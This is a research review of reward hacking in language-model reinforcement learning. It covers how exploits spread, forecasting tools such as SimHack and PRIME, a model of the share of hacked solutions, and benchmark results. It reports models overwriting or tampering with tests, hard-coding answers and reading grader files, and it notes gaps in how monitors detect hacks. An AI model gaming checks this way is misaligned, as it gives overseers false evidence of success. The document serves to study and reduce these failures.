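Difficulty does not guarantee hacking, though. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI found hacking harder to produce there by reinforcement learning than it had expected, and suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another.

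### How rare an exploit can be

Even on a task the model cannot solve honestly, training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. Prime Intellect tested how rare a behaviour can be and still come to dominate by asking its model for a story about an ancient forest, with no further rules, and rewarding a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
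|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The company concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rarer ones just take longer. The table supports this only for exploits common enough that the model soon produces them by chance. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so 0.16% would be a single story. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. At 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, with 128 stories per step. A word that appeared in one story in a million would turn up about once in 7,800 steps, and a training run of ordinary length might never reward it.

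Rare behaviours can also disappear before training reinforces them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool usually worked, but switching to another was better after two failures. When the models' initial example games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Later training kept rewarding the familiar tool and reduced the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much of this later training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

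The switch was the right move in these games rather than an exploit, but honest solutions that still earn reward can crowd out a rare exploit in the same way. Stories without "Tuesday" could not crowd it out, because they all scored lower than every story that contained it.

Natural exploits may be far rarer than any of Prime Intellect's words. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 answers that fit any of their 14 kinds of exploit among 174,760 responses from the original policy, and without the preparatory fine-tuning, no run showed exploitation within 300 steps. The starting frequency also doesn't determine by itself when exploitation becomes dominant. In the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, a model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where most of its answers were hacks.

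### Replacing solved tasks with harder ones

Developers don't usually keep training on tasks the model has stopped learning from. *DAPO* samples extra prompts and discards those whose responses all pass or all fail. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative that removes trivial and intractable problems from the task set in stages. The paper's own method estimates each problem's difficulty before the model attempts it.

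Other methods help the model solve hard tasks. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening of a worked solution and adjusts its length until the model succeeds at about the target rate. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) showed a model simpler sub-problems of 98 mathematics problems that it had always failed. With these, the model solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy on all 98 rose from 0% to 46.9%. Such help makes exploits less advantageous, because an honest solution can now earn the same reward.

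Solved tasks can also become useful again. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds plausible wrong answers to a group in which every response passed, so the accepted responses score above average again. An exploit in that group would also score above average. But honest solutions normally outnumber exploits on a solved task, and in the softmax case the more common kind gains.

Moving to harder tasks can reduce honest success. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model trained only on hard problems solved a growing share of those the original model couldn't solve, given 128 attempts at each. But it gradually forgot easy problems, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined the internal features of models trained on one problem at a time. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened features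 linked to solution steps such as substituting and simplifying, while very hard ones mostly strengthened features linked to wordy filler.

Replacing tasks also changes the hacked share at once, before the model has learned anything new. Write h for the honest success rate, the share of tasks that the model solves as intended, and e for the exploit rate, the share of the remaining tasks on which it finds an exploit that goes undetected. If the grader accepts every honest solution, and each task counts once, the hacked share is

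q = (1 − h)e / (h + (1 − h)e)

With made-up values of h = 0.9 and e = 0.1, about 1% of accepted solutions are exploits. If harder tasks cut h to 0.3 and leave e unchanged, that share rises to 19%. It falls again if the model learns to solve the new tasks honestly. But while h is low, the model can earn reward on most tasks only through exploits, so training may raise e before h recovers. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar reason why hacking began earlier in their runs when easy problems came first and hard ones last.

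The usual filters can make this worse, because they measure difficulty by how often the grader accepts a response. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 tasks every time. It cannot solve the other ten honestly, but they allow an exploit, which it finds in 5% of its responses. A filter like DAPO's discards the 90 solved tasks and any group of responses that all failed. Every remaining group contains at least one accepted exploit and no honest solution. If the exploit spreads to half of the responses, the 50% acceptance rate will make those ten tasks look ideally challenging. A developer can recognise the problem by auditing accepted responses, starting with tasks the model has only recently begun to pass.

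## Predicting when exploits will take over a given run

An audit finds exploits only after the model has produced them, and often after training has rewarded them. A developer planning an expensive run would like to know beforehand whether exploits will take it over, and at roughly which step. Very few people have made such a prediction and checked it against real runs. Deng and colleagues did so with SimHack, a simulator that forecasts the date before the run begins. Other researchers look for warning signs once training is under way. (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also tests predictions, in seven replications registered in advance, but its audit is meant to pick out dangerous graders before training.)

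### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng and colleagues want to predict when an untried training recipe will reach onset, which they define as the point when half of all responses are hacks. A recipe, in their usage, consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance, so SimHack predicts a spread of onset times rather than a single one.

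The simulator leaves out the model's billions of parameters. For each training problem it keeps three probabilities: that the next response is correct, that it is a hack, or that it is anything else. The starting values come from sampling the model before reinforcement learning. Each simulated step then goes as follows:

1. SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. For each one, it draws imaginary responses at random from the three probabilities. With a 30% chance of a correct response and a 2% chance of a hack, 16 draws might give five correct responses, one hack and ten failures.
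3. It scores each response against the others on the same problem, as GRPO does. In this example the six accepted responses each get an advantage of about +1.3, whether honest or not.
4. It updates the probabilities on every problem, including those that did not come up in this step.

The last step lets hacking spread. Each problem has a short list of learned numbers for the influence it sends and another for the influence it receives, with separate entries for correct responses and hacks. Combining the two lists gives the effect of a rewarded hack on one problem on the chance of hacking on another. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is

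Δ(next) = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

Here Δ is how much training has so far shifted the log-odds of a behaviour relative to ordinary failure on a given problem, and η is the learning rate. The sampled responses determine A, which amplifies or shrinks the existing shift, and b, which adds a new one.

To estimate the influence numbers, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten times on one recipe and adjusted the numbers until the simulator reproduced the observed mix of responses step by step. They then kept the numbers fixed, entered the starting probabilities and recipes for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, and simulated each recipe 100 times. The forecast used no data from the larger model's training.

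### How accurate the forecasts were

The full data set covers 325 training runs on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, with more than 19.3 million responses. Deng and colleagues planted one of two loopholes in each run. In 305 runs, the Overwrite loophole gave full reward to a program that passed tests the model wrote. In the other 20, the Lazy loophole gave full reward for passing only the examples printed in the problem.

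The main test used eight Overwrite recipes for the 4B model, with ten real runs of each. For comparison, the researchers also used five of the ten runs to predict the onset in the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
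| Penalty for misjudging early onsets (lower is better) | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A simulator can predict onset better than real runs here because onset varies so much between repeats. The median of five runs is a noisy estimate, whereas SimHack pools data from ten reference runs and averages over 100 simulations. Its advantage almost disappears in the last row, which shows predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. A cautious developer would care most about that step, and the five real runs predicted it better on three of the eight recipes.

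Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which uses a lower learning rate. The evaluation assigns the final training step to any run that never reaches onset, so most likely hacking never reached half of responses in those runs and both methods correctly predicted this. That forecast is useful, but the zero errors lower the average. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the method that uses five real runs.

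These scores come from a single loophole, and the Lazy loophole appears only as a demonstration on one recipe. The forecasts also need more compute than the ten reference runs, which took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or more than a million responses. That is about 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the default settings. Deng and colleagues don't report the compute used for this step, though it is needed only once per starting model.

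The definition of a hack also matters. Under the Overwrite loophole, a response counts as a hack if the model's own tests are weaker than the full hidden suite, even if its program passes that suite. The count therefore includes some correct solutions and failed attempts at hacking, so actual exploits can reach half of all responses no earlier than counted hacks do. SimHack's date marks the spread of a behaviour, and correctness might still be rising at that point. The Lazy count is stricter because a program must pass every printed example and fail every hidden test.

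### What moved the date

How often a behaviour occurred before training roughly predicted its spread in Prime Intellect's experiments, but predicted it poorly in the coding runs. An overall hacking rate combines behaviours with very different chances of spreading. Under the Lazy loophole, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually took over. One reason may be that hard-coding works on every problem, while each bug is specific to one.

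Where the first hacks occur also matters. Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how much rewarding a hack on each one increased hacking elsewhere. The top three were unrelated programming problems, and the responses to them all used shortcuts or stored answers. A developer could inspect such problems before training, even if the model rarely hacks on them.

Sampling more responses per problem made onset come earlier. If a model hacks on a problem 0.5% of the time, at least one response is a hack in about 8% of rounds with 16 responses and about 27% with 64, so training can reinforce the hack sooner. Part of the effect may come from measuring onset in steps. The number of problems per step stayed the same, so a step with 64 responses per problem contains four times as many responses as a step with 16. Onset can therefore come at an earlier step even if the model has produced at least as many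 responses by then.

Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems, where few honest solutions compete with hacks, then come last. The amount of data matters too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI model as the grader, training on a random fifth of the prompts sped up the whole process. Reward rose faster on the training prompts, but accuracy on new ones was worse.

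Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose an ordering of the training problems. They designed several by hand, kept the four with the most promising simulated results, and trained the model on each. They compared these with four other orderings: random, easy problems first, most hack-prone problems first, and most hack-prone problems last. Across all eight, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. The four chosen orderings reached onset 96.6% later on average than the other four, and their share of correct, non-hacking responses before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

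The paper's abstract describes this as training 96.6% longer without hacking. That overstates the result, because hacks can make up almost half of responses before onset, and the average used for comparison includes orderings that make hacking start earlier. Still, the problems and the loophole were the same in every case, so the order of the problems alone nearly doubled the time to onset. A developer whose run would have ended before the later onset could have avoided a takeover by reordering the problems, without fixing the grader.

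### Asking the model what the grader will accept

SimHack makes its forecast before training, while Beigi and colleagues look for a warning during training, in what the model has learned about its grader. They measure an ability they call PRIME, for "Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation". At each checkpoint, they showed their 14-billion-parameter coding model the same set of programs, which passed the flawed test suite but failed almost all of the complete one. Without showing it any test results, they asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

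The model began to judge correctness near step 27, to predict acceptance near step 47, and to explain the mechanism near step 103. The PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Higher scores were associated with less time until sustained hacking, about 20 steps at a score of 0.55 and more than 60 at 0.15.

The PRIME score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures. Twenty steps later, the hack rate averaged 37% for checkpoints that had a high score but fewer than 5% hacked responses, compared with 25% for those that had a low score but 15–30% hacked responses.

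The paper reports no false-alarm or miss rate for these forecasts, and it calls the 0.35 threshold descriptive. The AUROC values it reports, 0.85 to 0.90, measure how well the model's internal activations reveal the grades given to its answers, not how well PRIME predicts hacking. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

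The 40-step lead also depends on what hack rate counts as the start of hacking. Beigi's threshold is 25% of responses, Deng's is 50%, and EleutherAI uses 10% in its forecasts. In Beigi's run, the hack rate was about 25% at step 164 and 40% at step 180. If the log-odds of hacking had risen at that pace throughout, the rate would have passed 2% near step 100, 10% near step 139 and 50% near step 189. This rough extrapolation suggests that a developer who wanted to intervene at 2% would have had to act before the PRIME score reached 0.35.

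A high PRIME score doesn't always mean that hacking is coming. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed hacking by switching to the complete test suite, the score stayed at about 0.73. Hacking quickly resumed when the flawed suite returned, which shows that the score had detected a real tendency to hack, but whether the model acts on that tendency depends on the grader. Scores also can't be compared directly between models. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters ended with a higher score than the 14B model (0.82 versus 0.78) but a lower hack rate (0.48 versus 0.65).

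A model can know what a grader accepts without wanting to please it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to measure whether a model wants to please the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the size of the difference between the copies measures how far the model sides with the grader.

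On a test with short Python tasks, this gap averaged 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to hack its rewards. It also rose across four checkpoints of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could warn that the grader is rewarding something unintended, but they have not tested this or published an error rate for such a warning. When they checked the measure on models trained to please a known party, it identified the right party in 33 of 36 comparisons. The measure also takes a lot of compute, since each o3 checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, and a null result could mean only that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

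### Estimating exploits too rare to see

EleutherAI wanted to detect exploits while they were still too rare to show up in ordinary sampling, but it first needed a model that would learn to hack. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits did not fully solve the problem. After it, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to. When not asked, GPT-OSS exploited in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

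Smaller Qwen 3 models did learn to hack in Deng's runs, perhaps because each loophole worked on every problem in a run. EleutherAI instead used 26 kinds of exploit, each of which worked only against its own grader. The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that exploits would spread more slowly in EleutherAI's setting.

EleutherAI therefore continued with GPT-OSS 20B and used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI used importance sampling to estimate how often the model would exploit a grader. It started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. If an opening leads to an exploit 4% of the time, and the model writes it a millionth as often as the source that supplied it,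 the estimated rate is 4% of a millionth.

The openings came from a second copy of the model, which EleutherAI had fine-tuned on exploits without accompanying reasoning. The table compares the estimates with rates from direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
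| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Early estimates were too low by a factor of between several hundred and 100,000. Later ones exceeded 100%, which is possible because a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the average. The early estimates failed because the openings assumed that a model plans an exploit before writing it, but 35 of the 56 exploits that EleutherAI found at checkpoint 15 had no exploit-related words in the reasoning and looked like accidents. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar. At step 40, their model's reasoning treated 82% of the hacks it was shown as correct solutions, compared with 14% by step 200.

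The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the exploit types that later passed 10% from those that did not (an AUROC of 1.00). But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI warns that telling such models apart from the others is much easier than predicting the course of a single reinforcement learning run.

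*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial responses whose internal activations suggest they are closer to the rare event. It might therefore catch accidental exploits that planned openings miss, if the activations reveal them. The paper reports better estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

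### What carries over to frontier training

All the tests of SimHack, PRIME and EleutherAI's method began with exploits that the researchers already knew. Deng and colleagues planted the loophole and had a full test suite to label every response. Beigi and colleagues needed a set of known hacks to ask about. In frontier training, the damaging exploit may be one nobody has listed. *Breaking Bad* (2026) offers a possible way around this. Without using any examples of hacking, it identifies an internal state that grows stronger as a model's attempts fail and that precedes hacking. Such a signal could warn of an unfamiliar exploit, although failed attempts are also a normal part of solving hard problems.

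Missed hacks would also distort the forecasts. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the best model tested, GPT-5.2, found 63% of hacks when it could compare several responses and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Suppose a detector catches 63% of hacks and raises no false alarms. When it reports a hack rate of 50%, the true rate is 79%. Worse, SimHack would probably count the missed hacks as correct responses, which compete with hacks and slow hacking down.

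Detection rates also vary between models, so a correction measured on one may not fit another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set its monitors to wrongly flag 2% of honest passes. On one set of coding tasks, a monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could not see the models' reasoning caught 86% of hacks by GPT-OSS 20B but only 61% of those by models trained to have a particular character.

Developers also repair graders during a run, which changes what the model can gain from each behaviour. SimHack learned its influence numbers under a fixed grader and a fixed set of problems, so a repair or a new batch of tasks would require new reference runs. PRIME still gave some warning after a repair. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of their three loopholes for a model that was already hacking, the model moved to the remaining one, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps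 before its use did, less than half the original warning time. A fall in hacking can also mislead forecasters who extrapolate from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes runs in which early attempts to tamper with the grader failed, the model returned to honest work, and hacking later succeeded.

Small reference models may also be unable to find the exploits that a frontier model finds. In Beigi's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a hack rate of 0.08, while one with 7 billion ended at 0.48. Reference runs on the smaller model would have given SimHack few hacks to learn from. Size matters less when even a small model can exploit the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an AI judge to score medical answers against written criteria. The rate at which the judge wrongly gave credit rose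 by about 25 percentage points at all three model sizes, up to 32 billion parameters.

These methods transfer best to comparing training recipes for a kind of exploit that developers already know how to detect. That requires only ranking the recipes correctly, which SimHack mostly did, and an error of a few dozen steps would matter little. Predicting when exploits will take over a frontier run is much harder, and nobody has published a scored attempt. An imperfect warning could still be useful if it prompts developers to audit accepted responses while a clean checkpoint is recent enough to return to.

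## How assumptions about grader error lead to different dates

SimHack forecasts a single run against a fixed grader, and nobody can simulate everything developers change between model generations. But a much cruder calculation shows how people who agree about today's models can expect the crossover now, in a few generations, or never.

### A model with two rates

The calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. It reuses the earlier formula for the hacked share, in which h is the honest success rate and e is the rate of undetected exploits on the remaining tasks:

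q = e(1 − h) / (h + e(1 − h))

The denominator is the acceptance rate. For now, assume that the AI never exploits a task it can solve. Exploits are the majority of accepted solutions when e(1 − h) exceeds h, or

e > h / (1 − h)

| Honest success rate h | Exploit rate e above which exploits are the majority |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 (out of reach) |

If the AI genuinely solves 5% of tasks (h = 0.05), exploiting about one in 19 of the rest makes exploits as common as genuine solutions. At h = 0.5, it would have to exploit every task it can't solve to reach that point. Above h = 0.5, exploits can't become the majority, however bad the grader is.

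The fraction h / (1 − h) is the odds of honest success. The hacked share grows from one generation to the next only if e grows by a larger factor than those odds do. Suppose h rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while e doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The odds rise by a factor of 3.5, so the hacked share falls from 10% to 6%. A forecaster therefore has to predict both h and e to date the crossover. h depends partly on the developer, who can keep it low by replacing solved tasks with harder ones.

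### Three cases

| Case | h | e | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard coding tasks today | 0.05 | 0.10 | 66% |
| Doubling exploit rate, first generation | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Second generation | 0.3 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Third generation | 0.3 | 0.20 | 32% |
| Fourth generation | 0.3 | 0.40 | 48% |
| Fifth generation | 0.3 | 0.80 | 65% |
| Constant exploit rate, every generation | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10% |

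In the first case the crossover has already happened, even though the grader catches or prevents exploits on nine out of ten unsolved tasks. Out of 100 tasks, the AI solves 5 and exploits the grader on 9.5. But this result depends on including only very hard tasks. If the developer adds 100 easier tasks with h = 0.9 and the same e, the hacked share of all rewarded attempts falls to 10%.

In the second case, the hacked share starts to grow in the second generation, and exploits become the majority in the fifth. By then, the acceptance rate has risen from 34% to 86%, entirely because of exploits, since h stays constant. Correctness never falls, so reward hacking in the strict sense doesn't occur.

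That date depends more on how fast e grows than on its starting value. If e started at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the majority would arrive a little over two generations later. If e started at 0.05 but grew by 25% per generation instead of doubling, it would reach the threshold in almost ten generations rather than just over three.

In the third case, the crossover never comes. Models can still get better at finding exploits while e stays constant, because the exploit rate is the rate at which the AI attempts exploits on unsolved tasks, multiplied by the share of those attempts that the grader misses. If each generation attempts exploits twice as often as the last, e stays constant only if the share the grader misses halves each time.

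### Exploiting tasks that the AI could solve

Models also exploit tasks they can solve. Thaman describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 copied its answer from one of the grader's files. Once o3 could no longer reach the file, it solved the task honestly. Across all 13 models, tightening the test environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Most exploits therefore seem to have been unnecessary, although some would have failed the final check anyway.

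*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports a more extreme case in training on LeetCode problems. One model attempted to tamper with the tests in 90–99% of its responses, whether the problems were easy or hard. The attempt hid a failed solution about 30 percentage points more often on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest third. A correct program that also tampers with the tests is not an exploit in the sense used here, because it does the task, but rewarding it still reinforces the tampering.

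To allow for this in the model, let h be the share of tasks that the AI could solve honestly, and let s be the share of those on which it uses an exploit anyway. The hacked share becomes

q = (sh + e(1 − h)) / (h + e(1 − h))

and exploits are the majority when e > (1 − 2s)h / (1 − h). With h = 0.3 and s = 0.25, the threshold for e falls from 0.43 to 0.21, and the second case reaches it one generation sooner. If s is above one half, exploits are the majority whatever the value of e, even when the AI could solve nearly every task.

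Correctness can now fall too. If s rises from 0 to 0.25, the share of tasks solved honestly drops from 30% to 22.5%, with no loss of reward. Something like this happened in *Countdown-Code*, where two models abandoned solutions they could previously find.

### What benchmarks show about the exploit rate

The most direct measurements of e come from tasks with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. Any program that passes must violate the instructions, so h is zero and the pass rate is e.

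OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and 54% of another. On a set based on short contest problems, it passed 2.9%. In the illustrative model with h = 0.3, those rates would give hacked shares of 64%, 56% and 6%. Results from the same AI could therefore support either the first forecast or the third, depending on which tasks the forecaster chose.

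How often a model exploits its grader depends as much on the instructions as on the task. On another set of contest problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the grader in 34.5% of its runs under one prompt and in none under the strictest, which forbade reading the grader's files. Given that strictest prompt, another model, GLM-5.2, looked for a loophole in the wording.

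Exploit rates on impossible tasks may also overstate how often models exploit tasks that are merely hard, because a model given an impossible task could reasonably take the tests as the better guide to what the user wants. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents on 154 hard contest problems and found nine whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. The agents hard-coded answers on 22–44% of those nine problems (two to four per agent), but on only 0–2% of the other 145. Although nine problems is a small sample, the difference suggests that a high exploit rate can be a sign of broken tasks.

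Attempts count towards e only if they go undetected. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, 10.2% of 1,300 runs delivered a program with a clear attempt to bypass the grader, but none of those attempts earned reward. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), reviewers found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs, and eight of those runs had earned some reward before the reviewers cancelled it. Both benchmarks had strong defences, so the same models might have a higher e in a training environment with weaker checks. Audits also miss exploits that leave no traces, which is why *SWE-Marathon* calls its rates lower bounds.

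### Whether it grows from one generation to the next

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a history of the hacked share. The team, from the data company Scale AI, checked how successive models had passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which the team confirmed at least one deliberate exploit.

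| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

This looks like the second case until the rates peak. Both series then collapse within a single release, which a constant growth rate would not predict. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although 71 exploited tasks had disappeared from the count, so it seems to have legitimately solved most of the tasks its predecessor exploited. It is unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have done the same.

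Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, because the models did not all have the same access to the network or to the code's history. Rates were far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%.

Other benchmarks show no steady growth in exploitation either. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time, but warn that exploitation may have moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set.

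That possibility matters because h and e are unlikely to move independently. Exploit rates rose with task difficulty in Thaman's benchmark and in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on 20 tasks, found that more of the models tended to attempt exploits on tasks at the edge of their ability. Replacing solved tasks with harder ones can therefore raise the hacked share both by lowering h and by raising e. If h falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and e stays at 0.05, the share rises from 10% to 22%. If e also doubles, the share reaches 36%.

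A grader can also miss more errors because the work it checks has become more convincing. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, took code changes from 35 versions of a coding agent and asked three AI judges whether each change fixed the problem. The stronger the agent, the more often the judges accepted changes that had failed the tests, even after allowing for differences between tasks. In a repeat with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between an agent's ability and the judges' false acceptances averaged 0.94. This supports the second case as long as developers leave the judge unchanged. Li compared finished agents, so the results don't show how many more false acceptances training against the judge would add.

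Automatic tests can accept wrong solutions even when the agent isn't deliberately exploiting them. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five accepted solutions from 30 leading agents was wrong. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, h was about 0.62 and e about 0.44, because the original tests had accepted wrong solutions to 16.6 of the 37.8 tasks per hundred that the agent had not solved. The hacked share was only 21%, because the agent solved well over half of the tasks. These figures count every accepted wrong solution as hacked, so ordinary mistakes alone can produce an e of 0.44.

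### Longer programs and stronger models

Mistakes and exploits become harder to tell apart in large programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature. Held-out tests used the same features together. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test could combine all three in one query. The written specification required these combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets of tests.

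The study measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But code size is a weak predictor of the gap in any particular run (R² = 0.21).

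Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that the average gap narrowed as scores rose but did not disappear.

Over several generations, these two trends push the gap in opposite directions, because a stronger model should have a smaller gap on the same programs, but developers are likely to give it longer ones. A slope of 27 points per tenfold increase in length is about 8 points per doubling. If each generation writes programs twice as long as the last, it has to cut the gap at any given length by about 8 points to keep the overall gap from growing, or by about 16 if programs become four times as long. These figures are rough, because the first trend describes the worst runs and the second describes averages. Both trends also come from comparing tasks and models at one time, not from following a developer through successive releases.

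The gap can't substitute for e, either. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

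A grader that required only passing the visible tests would reward both programs. But a model that gets better at designing large programs should produce fewer databases whose parts don't fit together, while the same skill could help it find exploits. A forecaster who extrapolates the combined gap can't tell which kind of failure is changing.

More search widened the gap in several settings and did not reliably close it. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database but widened it by 25 points on the compiler. In an earlier study by the same team, reprinted with *SpecBench*, agents optimised code for graphics processors. The gap between apparent and real success grew from 26 percentage points after 10 rounds to 58 after 100, although the models did not change.

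### Earlier curves for reward models

Researchers had already used reward models, which predict the answers people prefer, to measure how optimising against a grader can turn from helpful to harmful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised answers against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure true quality.

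They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gain in true quality, R, followed one formula when they picked the best of n sampled answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial gains and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes them. With reinforcement learning, true quality peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. The peak is a crossover in the strict sense, because beyond it the proxy's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

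Larger proxies and more preference data led to better results, but the size of the model being trained mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence that a stronger model does not necessarily exploit a fixed grader more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and their models wrote text and had no files or tests to tamper with.

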